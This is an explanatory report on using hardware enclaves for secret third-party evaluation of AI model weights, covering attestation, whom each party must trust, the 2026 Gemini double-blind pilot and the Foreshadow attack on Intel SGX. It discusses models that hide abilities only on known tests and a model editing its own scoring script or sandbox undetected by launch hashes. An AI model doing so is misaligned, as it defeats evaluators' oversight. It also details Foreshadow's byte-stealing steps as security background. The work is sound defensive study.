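# Who must be trusted when AI model weights are placed in a hardware enclave for outside access

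## What an enclave promises and whom it asks you to trust

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the software of the company that operates it. The wider practice is called confidential computing, and cloud companies offer it to customers who want to process sensitive data on rented machines. AI developers could use an enclave to let an outside evaluator test a model without receiving its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study or retrain the model.

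Some tests need access that deep. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort evaluator access into three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and see some of its workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each piece of output. At the highest, the evaluator gets the weights, the architecture, the training data and the values the model computes on its way to an answer. They expect the most accurate risk assessments at this level, but they rate the danger of model theft as high wherever an evaluator can read a model's internals. They recommend enclaves, among other controls, and make the developer responsible for providing them.

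The evaluator also takes a risk, because a test loses its value once its questions reach the training data, and testing a model through the developer's own interface gives the developer every prompt in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and promises not to log prompts cannot rule out an accidental leak, and they cite an earlier analysis that found signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights to keep a test secret. Either side could end the deadlock by trusting the other. An enclave, such as the one Trask, Messing and colleagues used to test a Gemini model, moves much of that trust to third parties.

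### What the hardware does

On an ordinary rented machine, the operator can read everything. Disk encryption protects stored files and network encryption protects traffic, but the processor has to work on unencrypted data. The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many virtual ones, can access all the memory that holds that data.

Enclaves close this gap by encrypting the memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor fetches data from memory, decrypts it with a key unique to the workload, computes, and encrypts the result on its way out. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, its current version of the technology, AMD (2020) adds that a hardware random number generator produces the key and that the chip holds it in registers software cannot directly read. An operator who reads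 such a virtual machine's memory sees only ciphertext.

Encryption does not stop a hostile host from tampering with memory it cannot read. The host might overwrite a page with an older copy, so that the program acts on stale data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records the owner of every four-kilobyte page, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else. AMD's rule is that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The rule does not cover the shared pages that the machine uses to exchange data with disks and networks, and the software inside the machine has to encrypt that data itself.

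None of this helps a developer who cannot tell a real enclave from an imitation over a network. As the enclave starts, the chip therefore computes a hash of the software in the enclave's memory, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. Remote attestation proves that fingerprint to someone elsewhere. The chip produces a report containing the hash, the processor model and the firmware versions, and signs it with an attestation key, a secret that only the chip should hold. The vendor certifies the matching public key. AMD derives its signing key from the firmware version numbers and a secret fused into the chip, so a machine running old firmware cannot produce the signature of an updated one.

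A valid signature alone proves only that some enclave produced the report. An attacker could record a genuine report and resend it from an unprotected machine. To prevent this, the recipient supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, and the enclave adds the fingerprint of a public key that it has just generated. Only the enclave in the report can then decrypt what the recipient encrypts with that public key. This makes key release possible, in which the developer hands over the key to the weights only after accepting the report.

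### A protected process or a protected machine

Intel's SGX, the older design, protects a single process. The programmer splits an application into a trusted part, which runs in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which deals with the operating system and exchanges data with the trusted part through narrow, checked channels. This should leave little code to review, but many developers found the rewriting too laborious and turned to frameworks that run the whole application inside the enclave, which, as ANSSI notes, removes that advantage. SGX also ran memory-hungry programs slowly and had no support for graphics processors, so it is poorly suited to large models.

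AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing programs run inside a confidential virtual machine without changes to their source code, each machine gets its own encryption key, and the design can be extended to protect a graphics processor. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software in which one flaw can break the enclave. That base includes an entire operating system kernel, whereas a developer using SGX could hope to read most of the code they had to trust.

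### From the developer's storage to the graphics processor

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a reference design for moving a weights file into an enclave. The design is intended for commercial use of models, but the file moves the same way in an evaluation.

The weights file starts out unencrypted on the developer's own storage, where any employee with access or any intruder can copy it. An enclave in someone else's data centre does not prevent this. The developer encrypts the file with a data key, then normally encrypts that key with a second key protected by a key management system. The encrypted file can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, where the storage operator can copy it but not read it. A thief might still keep a copy in case the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

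The people who write the program that loads the weights and runs the model could steal the weights with a few lines of code that send the decrypted data out. The program contains no secrets, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source. But anyone who breaks into the computer that compiles the program could add the same lines to the finished version without changing the source that everyone has read. The best defence is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results match bit for bit.

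The cloud operator's host copies this program into memory and launches it. A dishonest operator could substitute a different program, but the hash would change, and no weights have arrived yet. The enclave then contacts the key management system through the host and presents its report with a temporary public key. A thief with a copy of an attestation key could do the same from an unprotected machine. He would sign a report describing the approved program, receive the data key, and decrypt his copy of the weights.

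If the report passes, the key management system encrypts the data key for the enclave and sends it back. Whoever controls that system can read the weights without using the enclave, so it matters where the system runs. The cloud operator's own key service is the most convenient choice and often has built-in support for checking enclaves. However, the operator can then technically decrypt the weights, and so can an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account and edits the access policy. If the developer runs the key management system on its own machine instead, the cloud operator no longer has to be trusted with the key, but the developer must check attestation reports itself, which is easy to get wrong. The system can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the two highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024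 report on protecting model weights in effect require this arrangement. It is awkward to build because some confidential virtual machines have no persistent storage in which to hide a key.

The enclave uses the data key to decrypt the weights inside the processor, where the enclave's software can read them and a flaw or back door in the firmware beneath it could expose them. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips have a protected mode called GPU confidential computing, in which the enclave encrypts the weights again before sending them to the graphics processor, which decrypts them in its private memory. This adds the maker of the graphics processor to those who could read the weights. With accelerators that lack such a mode, the weights travel between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not airtight.

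The evaluator can send its secret prompts in much the same way, by checking the report and then encrypting the prompts for the enclave. But the hardware shields the enclave's contents only from the host. Once the weights and prompts are in the same enclave, only the program running there keeps the developer from seeing the prompts and the evaluator from seeing the weights. Trask and colleagues therefore have both parties verify the hash and approve each other's code before anything runs.

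### What each party could do

Relying on an enclave means trusting the processor vendor's firmware as well as its signature on the reports. The lowest layers of that firmware are closed, and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because the vendor's certificates already underpin every report, so trusting its firmware adds no new party. They also point out that the vendor ships the same firmware to every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one of them. Both points are fair, but neither helps anyone find a mistake in the firmware. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel TDX, its reviewers could not get the source code of a component called MCHECK. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft also left out MCHECK, although the reviewers wrote that the security of all three components they did examine depends on it.

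| Party | What it could do alone | What a developer or evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor vendor | Certify an attestation key of its own and sign reports for enclaves that do not exist | Very little, since every check relies on the vendor's certificates |
| Graphics processor vendor | Certify an unprotected device, or sign firmware that exposes weights during use | The device's own report, which relies on the same vendor |
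| Firmware authors | Leave or plant a flaw underneath the isolation | The firmware version in the report, but seldom the source code |
| Cloud operator | Stop the enclave, watch its timing and memory access patterns, attach equipment to the machine; decrypt the weights outright if it runs the key management system | The hash of the software at launch, but not what happens in the building |
| Attestation service | Approve a forged or outdated report, so that an impostor receives the key | The report itself, by verifying it without the service |
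| Authors and builders of the enclave software | Send out weights or prompts while the enclave produces genuine reports | The source code, and the hash after an independent build |

Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. That is true when the manufacturer tries to steal weights alone, because even if a false attestation report got it the data key, it would still need the encrypted file, which is in someone else's storage. But a cloud operator who steals an attestation key or finds a flaw in the firmware doesn't need the manufacturer's help. The developers of the enclave software can also betray both sides on their own.

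### Four kinds of attacker

ANSSI distinguish four attackers, and the makers of the chips claim to resist only two of them.

Other tenants are customers whose programs run on the same physical machine. Ordinary virtual machines should already keep tenants apart, but ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer because they make it harder to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or to use a side channel, which leaks information through timing, memory access patterns or power use.

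A malicious administrator who controls the host's software can start and stop workloads, alter them before launch, and try to read or change their memory while they run. Vendors are mainly selling protection against this administrator. AMD treats the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the device drivers and all other virtual machines as hostile and possibly colluding. Intel more cautiously claims protection from "a broad range of software attacks". In its review of the first version of TDX, Google (2023) described the benefit to its customers as an assurance that Google itself cannot access a virtual machine's private data, even with full control of the kernel and hypervisor.

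An enclave's promised protection has documented exceptions. The hypervisor can always shut an enclave down or decline to run it. In 2020 AMD also listed several side channels that SEV-SNP does not block, including watching which pages of memory a program touches and reading the processor's performance counters. AMD reasoned that such methods typically reveal which program is running rather than the data inside it, and that careful programmers can write sensitive code so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Later AMD chips address some of these side channels. The promised protection against the administrator can also fail. Tom's Hardware covered a 2026 attack, Fabricked, that gave a malicious host full access to SEV-SNP memory through software alone.

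Someone with physical access to the server can also attack its memory. AMD distinguishes between removing memory chips to analyse them, which encryption defeats, and attacking the connection between processor and memory while the virtual machine runs. It placed the second kind of attack out of scope in 2020 as very complex and costly. The live attack uses a memory interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records or alters the traffic. Intel acknowledged that attackers with such devices could reach SGX attestation keys, but said its memory encryption was never meant to protect against them. In October 2025, after researchers had extended the method to newer memory, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that AMD would not provide mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left Intel's position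 unchanged.

This exclusion is serious for model weights. The cloud company that employs the administrator also controls the building, so the same employee could attack through software, which vendors try to resist, or tamper with the hardware, which they exclude. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to find a provider they trust or guard their own hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attack among RAND's conditions for the two highest security levels. In 2025, by their own statements, Intel and AMD did not offer that protection against someone tapping the memory of a running machine.

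AMD has since begun to shift its position. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access, even though the company considers such an attack outside the threat model. AMD now advertises "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 server processors, but its product page doesn't specify which attacks these stop. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, the largest of these processors is due in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027, so few rented machines can have the new protections yet.

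The remaining attacker in ANSSI's list is the manufacturer, along with anyone in its supply chain who can copy the hardware's secret keys and anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Vendors exclude this attacker too, and have little choice, because all the verification depends on the manufacturer being honest and its keys being safe.

### What a launch measurement leaves out

An attestation report describes the software that the host loaded at launch. SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine request a new report at any time, but the hash in that report still comes from the launch. ANSSI points out that an enclave can receive more pages of memory after it starts, and that nothing in the report reflects their contents. The original SGX did not allow such changes to an enclave's memory, but its second version does, to improve performance and flexibility.

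Designers get around this with a chain of signature checks. The measured code at the bottom is small enough to review, and it launches the next program only after checking that program's signature. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that handles the weights. Each program can also record a hash of the next in a log for a remote party to inspect. If one program fails to check the next properly, nothing loaded after it can be trusted. ANSSI reports that verification usually stops once the operating system kernel has started, before the application loads. Customers who rent confidential virtual machines often don't control even the first program in the chain.

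Even a complete chain would verify only what the software was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote login service, which lets an administrator log in and change the code after everyone has checked the hash. A programming error can also let an attacker use a malformed input to run his own instructions inside the enclave without changing the launch hash. And after a developer replaces a flawed enclave program, an attacker can launch the old version, which still produces a genuine report, and request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore tell developers to withdraw key access from every enclave program they retire.

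A launch hash measures the enclave only at startup, so it would not catch a model that later altered its own weights or test environment. This casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculative hope that if a highly capable model tried to make such changes from inside an enclave, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. Catching them would take additional software that keeps measuring the enclave as it runs, and a model able to rewrite its surroundings might be able to rewrite that software too.

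The measurement also does not cover the weights, because they arrive only after the developer has accepted the report. The launch hash identifies the program that loads the model, but not the model. A developer could supply a more cautious version than the one it sells, and the report would look the same. SEV-SNP lets the enclave add a block of its own data to a report, so the loading program could hash the weights as they arrive and include the result. The evaluator would then need a trustworthy hash of the commercial model for comparison, and would have to trust the loading program to hash the weights correctly.

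## A test of Gemini in which neither side saw the other's secrets

On 27 August 2026 Google announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models inside an enclave, without receiving the weights and without giving Google their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

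One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. It took its questions from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. Both used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets organisations run code on each other's data without handing the data over.

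The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had put on general release in July 2025. Google had called it the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A thief would have gained far less from it than from Google's best model of August 2026. The pilot shows that the procedure works on a real proprietary model, but it is weaker evidence that developers will use the procedure for their most valuable weights.

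### Why hide the test as well as the model

A developer may want to hide its inference code, the program that runs the model, as well as its weights, because the code reveals how the model is built. An evaluator may want to hide its questions because they could end up in the training data by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building checks of this kind into AI hardware, also describes how a developer who knew the questions could deliberately train the model to hide a dangerous ability on them, or to behave safely only on them.

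It is hard to say how often private tests leak. The analysis of 31 models that Trask and colleagues cite covered mathematical reasoning, and MINT Research attributes the "roughly half" figure to Trask and colleagues' own reading of it. The mathematics tests were public, so models could have picked them up from the web. That makes the analysis weak evidence about prompts that an evaluator sends privately through a developer's interface. Isaac and colleagues write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential. Neither they nor Trask and colleagues give an example of a private test that leaked through a developer's interface.

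The case for secrecy is stronger when the questions themselves are sensitive. A government institute may have questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks that it cannot show to a company, even one it trusts not to train on them. Isaac and colleagues say this privacy will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Such an institute cannot use the developer's ordinary interface, and the developer is unlikely to send it the weights.

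When both the model and the test are hidden, the developer might also substitute a tamer model than the one it sells, since the evaluator cannot inspect it. A dishonest host could run a different program and give the evaluator invented answers, and a dishonest evaluator could misreport how the model did on questions the developer never sees.

### From launch to result

The evaluators used a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel TDX processor and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in protected mode. The machine ran Confidential Space, Google's operating system for enclaves that several parties share. PySyft and Google's own software for running Gemini ran on top of it, along with an NVIDIA tool that checks the graphics processor's attestation.

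The enclave alone did not protect its two users from each other. Trask and colleagues explain their solution with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing what they own. With an enclave, they can agree on a short program that takes in each person's wealth, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each person reads the program, checks through attestation that the enclave is running it, and only then enters their figure. Cryptographers can solve the problem without special hardware, but the extra computation and communication can be prohibitive, according to *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post on automated auditing.

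For an evaluation, Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and grading code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
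4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock model or mock prompts, so that the other can write and debug its code without seeing the real ones.
5. Both parties upload their real code and their secrets over encrypted connections.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted it.

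The secrets enter the enclave before the final approvals, so both sides depend on PySyft not to run anything early.

AVERI's prompts came from the part of AILuminate that MLCommons holds in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

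MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and that the participants made only the method public. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. Google had to trust AVERI's grading, since the enclave protected the answers only until AVERI received them. Brundage has said that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

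Trask and colleagues say that computing speed falls by less than 5 per cent, but they take this figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements and report none of their own. They say most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

### Code that neither side wants to show

Both sides can easily approve the program in the millionaires' problem because it is short and contains nothing secret. In an evaluation, the developer's inference code and the evaluator's grading code may both contain trade secrets, in which case each side has to approve a program it is not allowed to read in full.

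Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. A program that runs a language model consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which anyone can look up in public libraries like PyTorch. The secret is how the developer combines them. So the developer may hide parts of its code if those parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data over a network. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code. The evaluator can then know that the hidden code has no direct way to send the prompts elsewhere, without learning what it computes. An evaluator can hide parts of its grading code the same way.

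However, the result also leaves the enclave, and an allow-list does little to control its contents. If the evaluator's hidden code could read the weights, it could steal them without a network connection. It could write them a few at a time into what looks like a table of scores, and the enclave would deliver the table. Trask and colleagues seem to have this danger in mind, because they require that the operations on the evaluator's list not leak the developer's intellectual property. But ordinary arithmetic can disguise a number, so whether an operation leaks anything depends on how the program uses it. It is safer to keep the evaluator's code away from the weights and limit the size of the result. In the pilot, a separate Google program served the model over a connection local to the machine, which suggests that AVERI's code handled only prompts and answers.

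The pilot also did not apply the allow-list to all of Google's code. Running Gemini on public libraries alone would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could not inspect and the tool could not check. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The concession is significant because Gemini can only process prompts once they are decrypted, so Google's software handled them unencrypted somewhere in the enclave. If the unchecked code could reach the network, or save data where Google could later collect it, it could have leaked the test while the enclave still produced genuine attestation reports. AVERI had to rely on the surrounding software to contain that code, or on Google not to have written code that leaked the test.

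### Google as owner, operator and verifier

According to Trask and colleagues, a customer can rely on an enclave if it thinks the cloud provider and hardware manufacturer are unlikely to collude. They add that the provider could not read the memory by physically inspecting it, although attacks on the live connection between processor and memory cast doubt on that.

The collusion argument depends on the assumption that the cloud provider is neutral and has little interest in the evaluation. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. From AVERI's point of view, the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions was running the machine. The enclave was supposed to make this acceptable, because Google would still have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA to look inside.

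That assurance is weaker for two further reasons. Google publishes the source code of the Confidential Space operating system and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source into an identical copy. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google and those outsiders that the published hash matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Elsewhere in their paper, Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which each participant checks the report without having to trust a central service, but the pilot did not implement it.

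Google could have read the evaluators' prompts without Intel's help. Its attestation service could have certified an unprotected machine as protected, and the evaluators would have encrypted their prompts for that machine. The pilot therefore did not meet the collusion condition for the evaluators' secrets, because one company acting alone could have broken the protection.

Nothing suggests that Google did this, and it would have taken deliberate fraud by its staff. In a test through Google's ordinary interface, one wrong logging setting could have saved the prompts for later training. The enclave makes such a mistake much harder, so it gave the evaluators good protection against carelessness at Google but considerably less against dishonesty.

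Google took very little risk. The weights stayed in its own cloud, where it could already read them, so it did not need Intel's memory encryption to protect them from the host. It only had to ensure that the evaluators received nothing beyond the model's answers. A developer without its own cloud would have to send its weights to a machine that another company owns and can physically access. Google's willingness to take part is almost no evidence of whether that would be wise.

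The 2024 trial that preceded the pilot comes closer to that developer's situation. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD SEV-SNP enclave with an H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services. Microsoft, rather than the developer or the evaluator, owned the machine and verified it. The group noted that anyone could run the attestation service in Microsoft's place, but the participants would then have to trust whoever did.

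The 2024 trial, however, involved no secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released to the public in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute contributed five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The researcher who wrote the test could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The test was meant to show whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it together. With everyone on the same call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the enclave to receive the files, run the test and return the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives the evaluation time only as "under two hours". The 28 minutes is probably a poor guide to how long a real case would take, since the test raised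 no legal concerns. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and they asked for something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

Most developers would need to run a secret test on valuable weights using a machine that belongs to someone else, and neither the 2024 trial nor the 2026 pilot did this. The 2024 trial used an outside host but involved no secrets. The 2026 pilot did involve secrets, but the developer hosted it.

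The participants are also the main source on the 2026 pilot. Half of the thirty people who signed the technical report list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined. Google was one of OpenMined's early funders, according to OpenMined. These ties don't make the account wrong, and the report openly discloses its gaps, but an independent security review would be stronger evidence.

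### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

A hash of the weights taken inside the enclave would identify the file AVERI tested, but it wouldn't show whether Google runs the same file for the public. Checking that would require a hash of the weights on Google's public-facing servers. Only Google can compute that hash, so the evaluator would have to trust what Google reports.

An honest developer might also fail to produce a match. Companies often serve a compressed copy of a model, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Two products with identical weights can also behave differently, because the developer may add hidden instructions, filter the questions and answers, or route some questions to another model, none of which changes the hash of the weights.

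Developers sometimes choose which version of a model to show. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that a frontier developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the best scorer. According to MINT Research, the developer was Meta, and the tests took place before it released Llama 4. An enclave would not have prevented this, because it could have produced a valid report for each of the 27 variants.

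An evaluator could check for a substituted model by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers. This would expose a crude swap, but a substitute might differ from the real model only when asked about a topic such as nerve agents. To catch that, the evaluator would have to send some of its secret questions to the public service, which would reveal them. That may be acceptable for a benchmark like AILuminate, because MLCommons keeps reserve prompts so that it can rotate them, but an institute with classified questions could not do it.

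*Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a more thorough answer by extending attestation to the public service. The developer and the auditor load the model and the test into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result with hashes of the weights and the code. Users later receive signed statements with the model's answers, so they can check that the answers came from the audited model. The design also calls for build steps that others can verify and an enclave that keeps nothing between prompts, so that no one can recover earlier prompts from it.

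This would deal with a substituted model much better than a hash that the developer reports itself, but the developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves as well. Every user would also depend on the chip vendor's signature, so a thief with an attestation key could pass off an unaudited model as an audited one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and suggests hardware that could prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. That would make it harder to prepare a special model for the audit, but it requires trust in the hardware throughout training, not only during a short evaluation.

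### A model that tampers with its own test

The launch hash cannot halt a model that alters its own weights or sandbox, though Trask and colleagues hope that attestation would. Halting such a model would require several things that attestation does not supply.

Suppose a model in a cybersecurity test finds a way to edit the script that scores it. To detect the change, some program would have to hash the script again during the test. The designers would have to choose the parts that should stay fixed, such as the weights, the scoring script and the sandbox rules, and hash only those, because the enclave's memory as a whole changes with every word the model produces. They would also have to keep the measuring program out of the model's reach.

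Someone would then have to act on a mismatch, because an attestation report is a signed statement and cannot stop a machine. A developer who sees a bad report can withhold the key to the weights, but once a test is running, the weights and prompts are already inside the enclave. An outside party would have to request new reports throughout the test and shut the enclave down if one failed. Even then, a fast model might do damage between two reports.

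A model could also cause harm without changing anything the hash covers, for instance by attacking another computer over a connection the test allows. Blocking that connection would be a better defence than measuring files. The pilot provides no evidence on any of this, because Gemini only answered prompts.

### Deeper access and whom it asks each side to trust

AVERI received Gemini's answers and nothing from inside the model. AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), calls this black-box access and argues that outsiders will increasingly need deeper access as the limits of such tests become apparent. White-box access, the deepest kind, includes the weights and all the activations, which are the values the model computes as it runs. The framework says that anything deeper than black-box access is rare and at the developer's discretion. Demand for outside audits will probably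 grow. MINT Research reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028.

A paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, proposes "glass-box" access. An enclave holds the model, and the evaluator studies its internals through a standard interface that returns useful signals but never the raw weights. A second mechanism controls everything that leaves the enclave. This access is meant to uncover what a model's answers may not reveal, such as abilities it suppresses or dangerous knowledge the developer only partly removed.

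The limit on what leaves the enclave has to be strict, because activations can reveal the weights. In the simplest case, a layer of the model multiplies a list of *n* input values, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *y* = *Wx*. An evaluator who records *n* independent inputs and their outputs can solve for *W* exactly. Real models add other operations between layers, but an evaluator with unlimited access to activations could still learn a great deal about the weights. The developer therefore has to trust whoever sets and enforces the limit. The evaluator has to trust that the interface reports the model's real activations, and would want to read the interface's code, especially if the developer wrote it.

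The glass-box paper describes three arrangements of who runs what, with "different trust distributions" to encourage developers to take part. Its abstract does not describe the arrangements, but in any design of this sort a great deal depends on who owns the machine, because whoever does not own it relies most on the enclave. If the developer owns it, as Google did, the weights are as safe as they were before, but the evaluator has to worry that its questions will be exposed. If the evaluator owns it, the questions are safe, but the developer has to rely on the enclave to withstand someone who can open the server. If an independent cloud company owns it, both sides are exposed to that company, although it has less reason to favour either of them.

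The glass-box paper judges existing confidential computing ready for production, but the evaluation interface still has to be built and tested. The first judgement is reasonable if the developer owns the machine. It is much harder to accept for frontier weights in another company's building, because Intel and AMD say their protections do not cover attacks on the memory of a running machine.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked on a similar design with Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves. The design would let an auditor record activations and steer the model, which means changing its internal values to see how its behaviour changes. The system would restrict and monitor what the auditor can export. Both sides would have to trust Tinfoil's platform as well as the chips, and Tinfoil has a commercial interest in presenting the arrangement as secure.

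The two sides can also give their secrets to a third party they both trust, without using an enclave. *TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarks, describes both this option and one that uses an enclave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a similar program in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts submit test data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and promises that nobody will train on the data. This arrangement is simpler than an enclave and avoids the question of who verifies the attestation. But it isn't designed to keep the host out, so a leak or a dishonest employee at NIST could expose either side's secrets.

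| Arrangement | What the developer has to trust | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, had its contents been secret | Microsoft, AMD, NVIDIA and OpenMined's software | The same parties |
| 2026 Gemini pilot | OpenMined's software to release only answers, and AVERI to grade them fairly | Google as operator, verifier and author of unchecked code; Intel, NVIDIA and OpenMined's software |
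| *Attestable Audits* | The chip vendor and the host's physical security, during the audit and afterwards in public use | The chip vendor and the host's physical security, but less of the developer's word about which model it sells |
| Glass-box design | The chip vendor, the owner of the machine and the limit on what leaves | The chip vendor, the owner of the machine and the accuracy of the interface |
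| NIST program | NIST | NIST |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place. Scale explains part of this gap. The Gemini pilot fitted on one graphics processor, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models, which are growing beyond trillions of parameters, to need clusters of many protected machines with encrypted links between them. Such clusters are their next step, but they also give the host more to observe. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of traffic between a cluster's processors could reveal proprietary information about the model.

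## Foreshadow and the repeated breaks of Intel SGX

The processor in the Gemini pilot used Intel's TDX, which has a short security record compared with Intel's older design, SGX. Intel introduced SGX in 2015, and researchers were attacking it by 2017, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Several of these attacks let whoever runs the machine read what is inside the enclave. Some also let them take the attestation key and pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

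### How Foreshadow reads an enclave

In January 2018 two research teams independently told Intel about a flaw that let a program outside an SGX enclave read the data inside it. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin et al., 2018), published that August, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to read the enclave's entire memory.

The flaw lies in transient execution. A modern processor starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished, and discards the results if the program took a different path or had no permission to read some data. The discarded work still affects the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache is measurably faster than reading from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can work out which data the discarded instructions touched.

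Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the processor decrypts an enclave's data before putting it in the cache. SGX had a different safeguard. When an outside program tried to read enclave memory, the processor returned a dummy value, even to instructions it would later discard. This had protected SGX from Meltdown, a similar attack on ordinary computers. But the processor applied the safeguard only after checking that the requested page of memory was available, and attackers could make that check fail by marking the page as unavailable. The processor would eventually raise an error, but first it passed the real data to the instructions waiting for it.

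Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, describe how to steal a single byte, which can take any of 256 values:

1. The attacker creates an array with 256 slots, one for each possible value.
2. The attacker gets the secret byte into the level-one cache, the one closest to the processor's core. Running the enclave may be enough. An administrator can instead move a page of enclave memory out and back in, which leaves the whole decrypted page in the cache.
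3. The attacker marks the page as unavailable, clears the 256 slots from the cache and tries to read the secret byte. Before the error arrives, the next instruction uses the byte to choose a slot. If the byte is 83, the processor loads slot 83 into the cache.
4. The processor discards this work. The attacker then times a read from every slot and finds that slot 83 is the fastest.

Repeating these steps yields the rest of the memory. An ordinary program can carry out the basic attack. With administrator rights, an attacker can copy all of an enclave's memory and register contents at any point in its execution, or read its memory without running the enclave.

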